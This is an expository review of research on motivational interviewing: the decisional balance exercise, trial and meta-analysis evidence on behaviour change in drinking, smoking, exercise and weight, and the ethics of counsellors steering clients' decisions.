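The founders of MI once recommended the decisional balance. Miller's 1983 paper described tipping a pair of scales towards change. The 1991 textbook used "decisional balance" both for a measure of where a client stood and for an exercise in which the client discussed both sides, and the 2002 edition defined MI as a method of "exploring and resolving ambivalence". Miller and Rose write that nobody noticed the ambiguity at the time. The 2002 edition also held that the client should be the one to voice the arguments for change, but a counsellor who explored both sides would be asking the client to argue against change as well.

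By 2009, Miller and Rollnick had changed their minds about decisional balance and included it in *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not*. In the 2013 edition of their textbook, they advised against using it with ambivalent clients and dropped "exploring ambivalence" from the definition of motivational interviewing.

Miller and Rose start from the idea that an ambivalent person's reasons for and against a change roughly balance. If a counsellor draws out both sets with equal care, as in a decisional balance exercise, both become more vivid and the person should come away about as ambivalent as before. Drawing out only the reasons for change should tip the balance towards change. So a counsellor who wants the client to change has no good reason to begin with a decisional balance.

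This argument is persuasive for clients whose reasons are evenly matched and who already know them. But, as Franklin observed, some people have never considered both sides together, and one side may turn out much weaker than they had assumed. Miller and Rose accept that a decisional balance could promote change when the pros heavily outweigh the cons, but reply that such a person is already well on the way to changing.

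Miller and Rose also question why anyone expected listing pros and cons to produce change. Researchers had observed that people's pros increasingly outweigh their cons as they approach a change, and some inferred that the exercise would help them change. But the shift may only be a sign that someone is getting ready, and the same doubt applies to change talk.

### Trials with drinkers and smokers

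Miller and Rose searched for every study up to 2012 that measured how a decisional balance affects behaviour. In one of them, Collins and Carey (2005) randomly assigned 131 college students with risky drinking to a 30-minute decisional balance conversation, a written version or an assessment alone. According to Gaume and colleagues, the groups did not differ at two weeks or six months in total consumption, heavy-drinking episodes, peak drinking or alcohol-related problems.

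Carey and colleagues (2006) tested the effect of adding a decisional balance to MI in a trial of 509 heavy-drinking students. Students received a basic motivational session, the same session with a decisional balance, or assessment alone. At one month, the basic session had improved every drinking outcome more than assessment alone, while the longer version had not. Carey's team suspected that the exercise had reminded students of what they liked about drinking. This is the best evidence that a decisional balance can weaken MI, but it is indirect. Only the basic session outperformed assessment alone, and a clear difference between the two versions would be stronger evidence.

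Magill, Stout and Apodaca (2013) studied recorded sessions from Project MATCH, a large American trial of alcohol treatments aimed at abstinence. Coders used five-point scales to rate how much each counsellor explored ambivalence and how much each built commitment, which included evoking change talk. A focus on commitment predicted better drinking outcomes among both outpatients and people who had just left residential treatment. A focus on ambivalence predicted heavier drinking among outpatients, and also among those leaving residential treatment who had not yet decided to change. But counsellors probably spend longer on ambivalence with clients who have more of it, and those clients might have drunk more anyway.

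A five-year study by Matzger, Kaskutas and Weisner (2005) has a similar weakness. People recovering from alcohol problems were twice as likely to stay in remission if they had not weighed the pros and cons of drinking. Some of those who had not may have had less to weigh, since people who had been through formal treatment weighed pros and cons more often.

The main contrary results come from LaBrie, Pedersen and colleagues (2006). In *Reducing heavy drinking in college males with the decisional balance*, they had sexually active male students who drank often discuss the pros and cons of drinking. A month later, the students drank on fewer days and had fewer drinks per occasion, while their sexual behaviour, which the interviewers had not addressed, did not change. The researchers concluded that the exercise could work as a brief intervention by itself. Miller and Rose object that the interviewers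 had not stayed neutral. After going through both sides, the interviewers used evocation, asking students to elaborate on their most important reasons for drinking less.

Two years later, LaBrie, Pedersen and Thompson reversed the topics. After a decisional balance about condoms, students scored higher on three measures of motivation to use them and reported using them more over the next 30 days, while their drinking stayed the same. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that students were just reporting all-round improvement. But students may have reported improvement in whatever the interviewer had asked about, and the researchers called for trials with true control groups.

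*Motivational interviewing and the decisional balance procedure for cessation induction in smokers* (Krigel, Grobe and colleagues, 2017) reports a study of 82 college smokers who had no intention of quitting. Half had a single MI session limited to a decisional balance, and half had health education about quitting. Students who did the decisional balance came to rate the advantages of smoking more highly, while those given health education rated them lower, and the two groups differed by half a standard deviation. Yet both groups smoked less, made more attempts to quit and were more motivated to quit, with no significant difference between them.

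The exercise changed what smokers thought of smoking without a detectable effect on how much they smoked. Seeing more disadvantages in smoking predicted quitting, as did a good relationship with the counsellor, but changes in the perceived advantages did not. Krigel and colleagues still warn against the exercise, though their trial doesn't show that evocation would have done better, because no group received it.

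Meta-analyses have not settled whether a decisional balance helps. One from 2012 found that face-to-face sessions for college drinkers had smaller effects when they included the exercise. Another, covering many of the same studies, found larger effects when it was included in programmes that give students feedback on their drinking. Miller and Rose checked the 12 studies behind the favourable result. By their account, two did not include a decisional balance and nine could not isolate its effect. The remaining study was the 2006 trial by Carey and colleagues, in which the exercise seemed to do harm.

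All this makes a decisional balance a poor choice for a counsellor who wants someone to drink less. There is less evidence that it makes people drink more, and neither Collins and Carey nor Krigel and colleagues found that it made behaviour worse.

### Before and after deciding

The effect may depend on whether the person has already decided. In *Pre- versus postdecisional deliberation and goal commitment*, Nenkov and Gollwitzer (2012) had people consider the pros and cons of a goal in four experiments. Some had already decided to pursue the goal and others had not. In the first two experiments, participants chose their own goals, such as finding a part-time job, and rated their commitment before and after listing the consequences of pursuing and not pursuing them.

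| Experiment | Participants | Measure | Undecided | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 students | Commitment (7-point scale), before and after | 5.7, then 5.2 | 6.1, then 6.6 |
| 2 | 118 students | Commitment (9-point scale), before and after | 7.1, then 6.8 | 7.6, then 7.9 |
| 3 | 87 adults | Average time spent on very hard anagrams | 314 seconds | 911 seconds |
| 4 | 87 students | Visited a website about the goal | 9% | 28% |

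Commitment fell among the undecided and rose among the decided. Nenkov and Gollwitzer suggest this happened because people who have made up their minds don't really weigh both sides, even when told to. In the second experiment, decided students rated the benefits they had listed as 80% likely to materialise on average, compared with 64% for undecided students, but the two groups rated the drawbacks almost equally likely. In the third, participants wrote down whatever consequences came to mind, and 43% of the decided listed a benefit first, compared with 8% of the undecided.

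Everyone in these experiments deliberated, so counsellors can't tell from them what would have happened without the exercise. In the fourth experiment, the groups also had different goals. Decided students considered improving their time management and undecided students their creativity, because earlier testing had shown that most students were decided about time management and undecided about creativity. Only 13 decided and four undecided students visited the websites, and busy students may find time-management tips more tempting.

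Nigg, Courneya and Estabrooks (1997) ran a trial with people who had already decided. They telephoned members of a fitness centre and took some of them through the pros and cons of continuing to attend. Those members kept up their attendance better than members who had discussed smoking or had received no such call. Miller and Rose accept that a decisional balance can strengthen a decision already made, but add that it is risky when the decision is shaky. The parent's plan to go without wine from Monday to Thursday looks shaky, because it is minutes old and hasn't been tested by a bad day.

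*The effects of pre-intervention mindset induction on a brief intervention*, a 2020 pilot trial with university students, offers some evidence about people who haven't decided. All the students received a decisional balance and feedback on their drinking. Beforehand, the researchers put some of them into a deliberative frame of mind, as when weighing a choice, and others into an implemental one, as when planning how to act on a choice. Over the next four weeks the deliberative group drank more and the implemental group less, and counsellors rated the deliberative group as more resistant. These results contradicted the researchers' hypothesis, so wishful analysis is a less likely explanation. They fit Nenkov and Gollwitzer's account, although the trial varied only the mindset, not the decisional balance.

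### When lower commitment is a good result

Nenkov and Gollwitzer's example of an unresolved question was "Should I switch my major or not?" If a student listed the consequences and concluded that their current major was fine, their commitment to switching would drop. An equivalent drop in an alcohol trial would count as a failure, but here it means the student has reached a decision.

The averages don't separate such a student from one who has merely become more hesitant, but the spread of the scores offers a hint. In the first experiment, the standard deviation among undecided students nearly doubled after the exercise, from 0.85 to 1.60. It would have stayed about the same if everyone had grown slightly more doubtful, so some students' scores probably changed a lot while others' hardly changed. The second experiment showed only a small increase, from 1.39 to 1.52, so the evidence is weak.

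Deliberating before a decision also has benefits that a commitment scale doesn't measure. In earlier experiments that Nenkov and Gollwitzer review, people in a deliberative mindset judged more realistically how much control they had, and predicted more accurately whether their romantic relationships would last. Both could help a person deciding whether to raise a child with their partner. But in another experiment they review, deliberating left undecided people feeling further from a decision to change. Someone who has gone over the same question for three years and wants to stop might reasonably see that as a drawback, whichever option they end up choosing.

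Miller and Rose suggest that when a counsellor has no preferred outcome, the work can be judged by whether clients make a choice they are satisfied and at peace with, and do not come to regret. Researchers who study medical decisions have developed questionnaires for this. To measure decisional conflict, they ask people whether they feel informed, sure of what matters to them, supported and certain. To measure regret, they ask later whether people would make the same choice again. They also check whether people's choices match their values, by asking what matters most to them and comparing the answer with the option they took.

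Each of these measures can mislead by itself. A person may feel no decisional conflict because they have never thought about the drawbacks of having a child, or because a confident counsellor has talked them into having one. Regret is difficult to measure among parents, who may find it hard to wish away a child they love, whatever they would have chosen with hindsight. Measuring the match between values and choice assumes that the person already held those values before the conversation. If the counsellor's questions helped to form them, a good match may partly reflect the counsellor's influence.

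The largest body of relevant evidence concerns patient decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or web pages that set out the options for a medical decision and the likely benefits and harms of each. Many include a values-clarification exercise, in which patients rate how much each consequence matters to them, much as Franklin assigned weights. The 2024 update of the Cochrane review, by Dawn Stacey and colleagues, covered 209 trials. People who used the aids were better informed and clearer about their values than people who received usual care, and they were more likely to choose an option that matched those values. The two groups did not clearly differ in regret.

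This is much better evidence for even-handed help than anything in the alcohol trials, because the outcomes measured suit that purpose. But it applies only partly to ambivalence. Decision aids combine information with values clarification, and someone choosing between treatments usually lacks the kind of information that someone undecided about having a child already has. The values exercise is the part closest to a decisional balance, and a trial of the whole aid can't show how much that exercise contributed.

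### Whether a counsellor can really be neutral

Carl Rogers, whose client-centred therapy was the source of MI's listening skills, wanted the client alone to provide the direction. The therapist would respond with "unconditional positive regard", which means accepting the client whatever they say. Rogers could leave the direction open partly because he thought people naturally move towards health and growth under the right conditions.

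Rogers's optimism found little support in a New Zealand trial on drinking by Sellman and colleagues (2001), which compared MI with non-directive counselling. The non-directive group did no better than people who received only the usual treatment for alcohol dependence. Rogers's optimism gives no guidance on whether to have a child, since either choice could lead to growth.

The psychologist Charles Truax doubted that Rogers was as non-directive as he intended. In 1966 he published an analysis of recordings from one of Rogers's long-term cases. Rogers responded with more warmth and empathy to some kinds of statement than to others, and over time the client tended to make more of the kinds he favoured. The analysis covered only one client, and those statements may have become more frequent because the client was getting better. But if a therapist as committed to following the client as Rogers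 was selective without meaning to be, other counsellors probably are too.

A decisional balance reduces this problem by requiring the counsellor to ask about every cell in the grid, but the counsellor can still respond unevenly to the answers. Miller and Rose note that clinicians who say they are using one may still pay more attention to the reasons for change, as LaBrie's interviewers did on purpose. They recommend that researchers code recordings for how counsellors respond after each kind of statement. Suppose the undecided person makes 20 statements in favour of having a child and 20 against, and the counsellor reflects 15 of the first set and nine of the second. Both sides of the grid would be full, but the counsellor would have reflected 75% of the reasons for having a child and 45% of the reasons against. A supervisor can use these percentages to measure how neutral the counsellor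 was.

Counting the client's own statements would be a poorer test of neutrality. A client who has one strong reason on one side and a dozen on the other should produce a lopsided list if nobody steers, and a counsellor who evened it out would be favouring the side with fewer reasons. In the cannabis trial by Llanes and colleagues, the neutral interviewers heard almost as many reasons against using cannabis as for using it, but that balance doesn't by itself show that they were neutral.

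Even perfectly balanced responses can favour one side when one option happens by default, because anything that prolongs ambivalence helps that option. If the person undecided about a child leaves each session as torn as before, years of careful exploration make it more likely that they will never have one, because fertility declines with age. The parent who stays undecided about the evening wine goes on drinking it. The counsellor can at least make the default explicit by giving "wait another two years" its own columns in the table, with gains and losses, and by asking when waiting would become a decision.

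## How much motivational interviewing changes behaviour

Researchers who test MI count drinks, cigarettes, kilograms or steps, and treat a move towards the target behaviour as success. They rarely ask clients whether they are at peace with a decision. On these behavioural measures, MI has a small effect on average. The effect is clearest when MI is compared with no treatment, and mostly disappears when it is compared with another treatment.

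### Ninety-three trials of drinking and drug use

The main recent review on alcohol and drugs is *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol, drugs, or both?* (2023) from Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence. It combined 93 randomised trials with 22,776 participants. Clients had between one and nine sessions, lasting from 10 minutes to almost two and a half hours.

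The trials measured substance use in different ways, so the reviewers converted the results to standardised mean differences (SMDs). An SMD is the gap between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. If weekly drinking in a trial had a standard deviation of 10 drinks, an SMD of 0.20 in favour of MI would mean two fewer drinks a week.

An SMD can also be converted into the probability that a randomly chosen MI client does better than a randomly chosen member of the control group, if outcomes in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread. The difference between the two people's outcomes, in standard deviations, then has a mean equal to the SMD and a standard deviation of √2, because both outcomes vary. The MI client does better when this difference is above zero, which has probability Φ(SMD/√2), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below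 x.

With an SMD of 0.20, a randomly chosen person who received MI has about a 56% chance, Φ(0.14), of doing better than a randomly chosen person in the comparison group. With an SMD of 0.48, the chance is about 63%, Φ(0.34). If MI had no effect, it would be 50%. These percentages are approximate because real drinking data are skewed by a few people who drink far more than the rest.

The table gives Cochrane's results for substance use. Positive numbers favour MI, brackets show 95% confidence intervals, and each cell ends with the reviewers' rating of how certain the evidence is, from very low to high.

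| MI against | Straight after treatment | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.48 (0.07 to 0.89), low | 0.20 (0.12 to 0.28), very low | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.20), low | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.25), very low |
| Treatment as usual | −0.14 (−0.27 to −0.02), very low | 0.07 (−0.03 to 0.17), low | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.22), low | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17), low |
| Assessment and feedback | no trials | 0.09 (−0.05 to 0.23), low | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.40), moderate | 0.24 (0.07 to 0.41), moderate |
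| Another active treatment | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.29), low | 0.05 (−0.03 to 0.13), low | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17), low | 0.03 (−0.07 to 0.13), low |

The largest figure, 0.48, comes from only six trials with 471 people, and its confidence interval runs from almost no effect to a large one. The 0.20 beside it comes from 19 trials with 3,351 people. The reviewers report "no difference" between motivational interviewing and no intervention in the long term, but the estimate is 0.12, the same as in the medium term. The long-term estimate is less precise because fewer trials followed people for that long, and the effect may not have faded.

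At medium- and long-term follow-up, MI had its largest effects when compared with assessment and feedback, in which people received reading material and could ask questions but had no counselling. This suggests that counselling adds something beyond information. But the long-term figure comes from only three trials, and each column draws on different trials, so the row doesn't follow one group of people over time.

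The reviewers found no clear effect on readiness to change, even though motivational interviewing is supposed to work by strengthening motivation. Compared with no intervention, the standardised mean difference was 0.05 across five trials with 1,495 people. They judged 69 of the 93 trials to be at high risk of bias in at least one respect.

Prevention Services Clearinghouse's *Motivational Interviewing*, a US government assessment, rates MI "well-supported", although most of the results it lists showed no effect. Of 109 results on adults' substance use, from 15 studies, 16 favoured MI, two favoured the comparison group and 91 showed no effect. All 33 results for young people showed no effect. The rating requires favourable effects in at least two sound studies, one of them lasting a year or more. It does not depend on the average effect, so a programme can earn it even when that effect is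 small.

### Why expectations were higher

The average looked much larger in 2005, when *Motivational interviewing* (Hettema, Steele and Miller) pooled 72 trials on a range of problems. It found a short-term effect of 0.77, which fell to 0.30 at follow-ups of up to a year. By the conversion above, an MI client would do better than a control 71% of the time at first and 58% later. Lundahl and colleagues (2010) then pooled 119 studies and found an average of 0.22, which Llanes and colleagues still quoted in 2025. *Fresh Start* (2026), a trial of virtual reality for young drinkers, reports that newer analyses using each participant's data suggest brief MI has smaller and shorter-lived effects on drinking than earlier estimates indicated.

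These averages mix different problems and comparison groups, so part of the fall may reflect which trials they include. The main pattern was already visible in *The efficacy of motivational interviewing* (2003), in which Burke, Arkowitz and Menchola found effect sizes of 0.25 to 0.57 against no treatment or placebo for alcohol, drugs, and diet and exercise, but no advantage over other active treatments.

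Large alcohol trials had similar results. Project MATCH randomly assigned more than 1,700 people with alcohol dependence to one of three treatments: four sessions of motivational enhancement therapy (MET), a version of MI that adds feedback on the client's own test results; 12 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy; or 12 sessions based on the Alcoholics Anonymous programme. In every group, the share of days without alcohol rose from about 20% to over 80%, and the treatments differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations. MET had the advantage of needing only a third as many sessions. But Project MATCH had no untreated group, so nobody can tell how much people would have improved without treatment.

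The United Kingdom Alcohol Treatment Trial also lacked a minimal-treatment control group. Its 742 participants did about equally well with three sessions of MI or eight sessions of a therapy that builds a supportive network of family and friends. A later British trial, SIPS, did have such a group. It gave 756 drinkers in primary care a leaflet (the control), five minutes of advice or 20 minutes of counselling based on MI, and found no difference between the three groups.

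### Smoking, exercise and weight

The evidence that MI helps people quit smoking has weakened. In 2015, Cochrane's reviewers found that people who had MI were 26% more likely to quit than people who had brief advice or usual care. Their 2019 update, *Does motivational interviewing help people quit smoking*, concludes that there is not enough evidence to show whether MI helps. In one comparison, smokers who had more intensive MI seemed 23% more likely to quit than those who had less, but the difference vanished when the reviewers removed three of the five trials because of possible bias.

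*Effectiveness of behavioural interventions with motivational interviewing on physical activity outcomes* (Zhu, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) combined 97 trials with 27,811 participants. Programmes that included MI increased total physical activity by 0.45 standard deviations, or 1,323 extra steps a day based on a typical standard deviation of 2,940 steps. The reviewers found no evidence of a benefit beyond one year, and the pattern of results suggested that some unfavourable trials had gone unpublished.

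Most of those trials compared MI with little or no support. Zhu and colleagues found no clear difference between MI and programmes of similar intensity without it. They suggest that the amount of support may explain the benefit, but their data don't settle this. The estimate for total activity in that comparison was 0.43, almost as large as the overall figure, but it came from seven trials and the confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.93. For moderate to vigorous activity, the estimate was 0.02, from two trials.

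The evidence on weight loss is less favourable. *Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing in Managing Overweight and Obesity* (Michalopoulou, Ferrey and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 46 studies with 11,077 participants and found no evidence that MI adds anything to a weight-management programme, as McKnight's Senior Living reported. People in programmes with MI did lose 0.88 kg more at six months than those given minimal help. In the trial *Behavioral weight-loss treatment plus motivational interviewing versus attention control* (Moss, Tobin and colleagues, 2017), people in a weight-loss programme had either two sessions of MI or two sessions with equal attention but no MI. The groups did not differ even in how important change seemed to them or how ready they felt for it.

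Results in physiotherapy are similarly split. *Physical therapist-delivered motivational interviewing and health-related behaviour change* (Wintle, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) found that MI slightly increased activity among patients otherwise receiving minimal care, but added nothing to full rehabilitation. Among people with both psychosis and a substance use disorder, *Efficacy of Motivational Interviewing in Treating Co-occurring Psychosis and Substance Use Disorder* (2021) reports an effect on substance use of 0.06 for MI alone, which was not significant, and 0.15 for MI combined with other treatment.

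*Personalized Feedback Interventions for Indicated Prevention of Gambling Disorder* (2025) compares programmes that give gamblers feedback on their habits, and its results favour MI. Programmes that used MI principles reduced gambling and its harms by 0.19 standard deviations, compared with 0.02 for those that did not. But this comparison is between separate trials, and programmes with a therapist also did better than those without one (0.18 against 0.03), so human contact may explain some of the difference.

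### Steering against listening

None of these averages shows which part of MI matters. Three trials with problem drinkers provide better evidence on this because they compare MI with similar listening without the steering.

Sellman, Sullivan and colleagues (2001), in *A randomized controlled trial of motivational enhancement therapy (MET)*, studied 122 patients with mild to moderate alcohol dependence in Christchurch, New Zealand. Every patient first had a session of feedback and education. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four sessions of MET, four sessions of non-directive reflective listening, or no further counselling. Six months after treatment, an interviewer who did not know the patients' groups asked how often they had drunk 10 or more standard drinks. In the MET group, 42.9% had done so at least six times, compared with 62.5% in the listening group and 65.0% in the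 group with no further counselling.

This is the best evidence that steering changes behaviour. Everyone had the initial feedback, so that session cannot explain the gap. But the percentages come from small groups (18 of 42, 25 of 40 and 26 of 40 patients). A simple test of MET against listening on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The published p-value of 0.04 compares MET with both other groups. The three groups also did not differ in general functioning.

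In a cleaner comparison, Morgenstern, Kuerbis and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 89 problem drinkers to full MI, "spirit-only" MI or changing on their own (*Motivational interviewing*). Spirit-only counsellors offered the same warmth and empathy but were forbidden to evoke change talk (*Exploration of Treatment Matching to Problem Drinker Characteristics*). Clients in full MI voiced more change talk than spirit-only clients, but all three groups had reduced their drinking equally by the end of the eight weeks. An unplanned analysis suggested that drinking fell faster with full MI.

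The team repeated the trial with 139 people and published the results in 2017 (described in Recovery Research Institute's *Testing the active ingredients of motivational interviewing to reduce alcohol use*). All three groups received brief advice. One group then had four sessions of full MI and another had four sessions of spirit-only MI, each lasting 45 to 60 minutes. Recordings confirmed that full MI contained more evocation and direction, while spirit-only counsellors scored higher on empathy. Average drinking fell from about 30 drinks a week to 25, and neither kind of MI did better than advice alone.

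Listening did not outperform the control group in any of the three trials, so it would be wrong to credit it with reducing drinking. The Morgenstern trials suggest that steering changes what people say without changing how much they drink, at least over eight weeks. Sellman and colleagues followed patients for longer. The benefit they found may take time to appear, or it may have been partly luck.

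The 2017 trial was also a hard test for any counselling, because participants had answered advertisements for people who wanted to drink less and reported their drinking in twice-daily surveys during four of the study weeks. Someone who has already chosen to cut down may need little more than advice and a way to keep count. The parent is in that position on a good morning, but perhaps not at nine in the evening. MI should have helped the less motivated participants most, but the researchers found no sign of this.

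Catley, Goggin and colleagues, in *A randomized trial of motivational interviewing* (2016), recruited a much less committed group of 255 daily smokers. Their low desire to quit should have made them good candidates for MI. The researchers assigned them to four sessions of MI, four sessions of health education without MI's characteristic elements, or one session of brief advice.

| After six months | MI | Health education | Brief advice |
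|---|---|---|---|
| Had tried to quit | 52.0% | 60.8% | 45.1% |
| Had stopped smoking, confirmed by a biochemical test | 2.9% | 7.8% | 0.0% |

The differences in quit attempts were not significant, and the abstinence rates amount to roughly three people with MI and eight with health education. The result for motivation was clearer, as it rose 0.36 standard deviations more with health education than with MI. Several of the researchers had earned fees for MI training, so a bias towards education is unlikely.

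This result is some evidence against the theory that people argue themselves out of a change when someone else supplies the reasons, because smokers became more motivated after health educators told them why and how to quit. Perhaps calm information differs enough from pressure to avoid that reaction. However, in *An Adaptation of Motivational Interviewing Increases Quit Attempts in Smokers With Serious Mental Illness* (Steinberg, Williams and colleagues, 2016), one session of MI plus personal feedback led to more attempts to quit than one session of interactive education.

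### Three critiques

In *What's wrong with motivational interviewing?* (2025), Forsberg, Forsberg and Miller discuss three criticisms of MI and accept much of each. Their concessions are more credible than their defences because Miller earns royalties from MI and Lars Forsberg part-owns a company that assesses how well people practise it.

The first criticism is that MI has no stable definition. Miller and Rollnick listed five principles in 1991 and four in 2002, then replaced these with the four tasks in 2013. Research on client language explains some of the changes, such as the growing attention to change talk after 2003, but Forsberg and colleagues concede that others came without an explanation. Most trials also combine MI with another treatment, and a manual for MI on its own appeared only recently. Anyone may claim to practise MI without permission or a certificate. Forsberg and colleagues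 compare this to open-source software, because openness helps a method spread but leaves nobody in charge of quality.

Critics also say that MI lacks a theory. Forsberg and colleagues agree that MI grew out of watching clinical practice, and reply that doctors have discovered effective medicines by accident too. That is a fair defence of using MI where it works. A theory would be more useful where MI fails, because researchers could use it to predict which clients should benefit. Without one, they can attribute almost any null result to the wrong clients or to poor delivery.

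The third criticism is that MI is only good counselling under another name. Miller and a colleague reviewed 70 years of research and identified eight qualities of therapists whose clients do better, including empathy, acceptance and hope. MI training had covered seven of them from the start, and the latest textbook added the eighth, genuineness. Forsberg and colleagues answer that MI also works on change talk and sustain talk, and that this improves outcomes beyond the effect of a good relationship.

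Their main experimental evidence on outcomes is the three trials with problem drinkers. They count two in MI's favour, including the 2012 trial, because drinking fell faster in its MI group. But that result came from the unplanned analysis, and the groups did not differ by the end. Since one small trial favoured MI and the other two found no final difference, this criticism is stronger than they acknowledge.

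### What the trials called MI

All the pooled figures measure the effect of MI only if the counsellors were practising it, which often can't be checked. Zhu and colleagues planned to repeat their analysis without the trials in which counsellors followed the method poorly, but too few trials reported their fidelity checks well enough. In Wintle and colleagues' review, five of the nine trials confirmed with a validated measure that the physiotherapists were using MI. Cochrane's reviewers ask researchers to report the quality of delivery so that future reviews can leave out trials in which counsellors weren't practising MI.

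Suppose half the trials in a review tested skilled MI and found an effect of 0.30, while the other half tested ordinary advice labelled as MI and found no effect. If all the trials carried equal weight, the pooled effect would be 0.15. It would also be 0.15 if every counsellor had been skilled and MI had only that small an effect. A hospital deciding whether to train its staff would want to know which is true, but it couldn't find out from the average.

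In the available evidence, trials that took more care over how MI was delivered have tended to find smaller effects, contrary to what MI's supporters might expect. Hettema, Steele and Miller found larger effects in trials that did not use a manual. Forsberg and colleagues cite a later meta-analysis of MI in medical settings, in which trials that measured fidelity had smaller effects than trials that did not. They also point to Miller's unsuccessful trial with drug users, in which he had trained and supervised the therapists himself. They suggest that manuals and scoring systems may miss some important skill. Another explanation is that researchers who check fidelity also run stricter trials, which tend to produce smaller effects.

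Control groups may also receive some MI. *Fresh Start* notes that MI-inspired techniques are among those that addiction counsellors in community settings use most. If the counsellors who provide "treatment as usual" already ask open questions and reflect what clients say, a trial compares MI with a weaker dose of MI, and researchers who score only the MI sessions would not detect this.

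## Who may choose the direction of change

Even a small effect on behaviour raises the question of who chose the behaviour. An MI counsellor influences that choice first by helping to set the target behaviour and then by favouring one side of the client's ambivalence. The parent in the weeknight conversation agreed to talk about cutting down, but never agreed that the counsellor would pass over the appeal of the evening drink, and may not have noticed it happening.

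Miller (1994), in *On the Ethics of Motivational Intervention*, gave an early answer to the charge that motivational interviewing (MI) is manipulative. He writes that the problem typically arises when a therapist sees a need for change and the client does not. Therapists' responses can range from passivity to coercion, and ethical concerns arise when the response seems not to fit the client's readiness. Miller places MI between these extremes, because the counsellor tries to make clients notice a conflict between their behaviour and their deeper values.

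He also points out that the word "manipulative" both describes a method and condemns it. As a description, it could mean that the method changes behaviour, that it does so in people who didn't ask to change, or that it works through processes that aren't immediately apparent. Changing behaviour isn't objectionable by itself, since every successful treatment does it. Influencing people who haven't asked is more troubling, though doctors often raise smoking with patients who came about something else, and few people object. A hidden process is harder to excuse. A patient who hears "you should stop smoking" knows that the doctor is trying to influence them and can discount the advice, but a client who hears a counsellor repeat their reasons for quitting and not their reasons for smoking may believe they reached their view unaided.

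In *Motivational Interviewing: A Special Ethical Dilemma?*, Withers (1995) questioned whether MI raises different ethical issues from other psychological therapies, and suggested separating the goals of therapy from the means. A counsellor can pursue a good goal by bad means, such as frightening a drinker with invented test results, or a bad goal by gentle means, such as listening kindly to a gambler's reasons for betting more.

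In *The ethics of motivational interviewing revisited*, Miller (1995) replied that a method is hard to judge apart from its goals and setting, and that understanding better how MI works might help. The evidence on how it works is still unclear, which matters for the ethics. If evocation only reveals who is ready to change, it doesn't manipulate anyone into changing, but then counsellors have little reason to steer. A defender of MI can't comfortably claim both that steering makes the method work and that steering has too little influence to worry about.

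### Rules about whose interests count

In their 2009 list of things that MI is not, its founders, Miller and Rollnick, write that it would be unethical to use MI to sell a product, fill private treatment beds or get consent for research. They hold that the change must be in the client's own interest, not that of another person, a service or an organisation.

That is clear enough for a car dealer, but less clear for a counsellor at a private clinic who draws out a patient's reasons for staying another month. The patient may well benefit, and the clinic earns money from the longer stay. Whether the counsellor has broken the rule seems to depend on their purpose, which outsiders can't check and the counsellor may misjudge.

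According to the ethical guidelines in Miller and Rollnick's textbooks, the more a counsellor personally has at stake in an outcome, the less appropriate it is to evoke reasons for it. The guidelines rule it out entirely when the counsellor has both a personal stake and coercive power over the client.

The stake can be personal rather than financial. Suppose the person undecided about having a child has a mother who wants a grandchild and has read about MI. She asks, "What would you love most about being a parent?", listens warmly and asks for more. Her technique might be excellent, but she still has a stake in the decision.

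In *Understanding Motivational Interviewing*, an online question-and-answer session, Miller says that he avoids evoking with his children, let alone his wife, because he is not detached enough from the outcome. Rollnick agrees that MI is of limited use at home for changing someone's behaviour, but sees no such problem if the aim is to help them grow and thrive. That distinction seems too easy, because most parents who push a child towards medicine or marriage would say that they want the child to thrive.

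Probation and other court-ordered treatment involve coercive power. Miller and Rollnick accept MI in these settings, again on condition that the change is in the client's own interest. A probation officer can report a client to the court but usually gains nothing personally from the client's sobriety. The guidelines would therefore allow the officer to evoke reasons for sobriety, but not if the officer's pay depended on how many clients finished a programme.

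### Why good intentions do not settle the target

These rules exclude some people from steering, but they don't identify which changes a disinterested counsellor may steer towards. Black and Forsberg (2020), in *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care*, ask what in MI would prevent its use for inappropriate ends, such as getting migrants to cooperate with their own deportation. The obvious candidates are the attitudes that trainers teach alongside the techniques, especially compassion and respect for the client's autonomy.

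What the client wants seems an inadequate test of where a counsellor may steer, although respect for autonomy might suggest it. Black and Forsberg imagine a bookmaker who uses MI to encourage a thrill-seeking customer to place bets that could win a fortune but will probably lose a lot of money. Most people would be uneasy about this, even though the customer really does want to bet. The test also excludes too much, because some things are good for people who don't want them.

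The principle of compassion excludes the bookmaker, because Miller and Rollnick say it rules out practising MI for one's own benefit. But it concerns the practitioner's motives, and well-meaning practitioners can be wrong. In Black and Forsberg's example, a cancer specialist sincerely believes that another cycle of chemotherapy is best for a patient and steers the patient towards it, although there are many reasons against it, perhaps from the patient's own point of view.

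The two tests can conflict, so using both doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the specialist is right that more chemotherapy would be best, but the patient has thought it over and refuses. Compassion is a reason to seek the patient's consent, while respect for autonomy is a reason to leave the patient alone. MI's list of attitudes doesn't settle which should prevail. Black and Forsberg conclude that people have to justify a target on grounds outside the method, including the expected benefit to the client or to others, how far the conversation is likely to respect the client's autonomy, and the social and institutional setting.

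Miller could reply, in the spirit of Withers's question, that other therapists' attitudes don't identify the right goals either. That is true, but a therapist who follows the client's lead needs such guidance less than one who favours a side. Black and Forsberg add that the decision should not be left to individual practitioners or institutions. They don't say who should make it instead, which is a serious gap for a hospital that has to write a policy.

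Lisa Forsberg also co-wrote with Miller the 2025 review of criticisms of MI. Forsberg and colleagues left the ethical criticisms for a second article, which does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

### Whether evoking is manipulation

A counsellor with an acceptable target may still pursue it by unacceptable means. Black and Forsberg define manipulation, following T. M. Wilkinson's article on nudging, as intentional conduct that infringes people's autonomy by "subverting and insulting their decision-making powers". They worry that reinforcing any statement may influence behaviour, whether or not the statement reflects what the client deeply values. A counsellor who plays down good reasons against a choice may keep the client from thinking it through properly.

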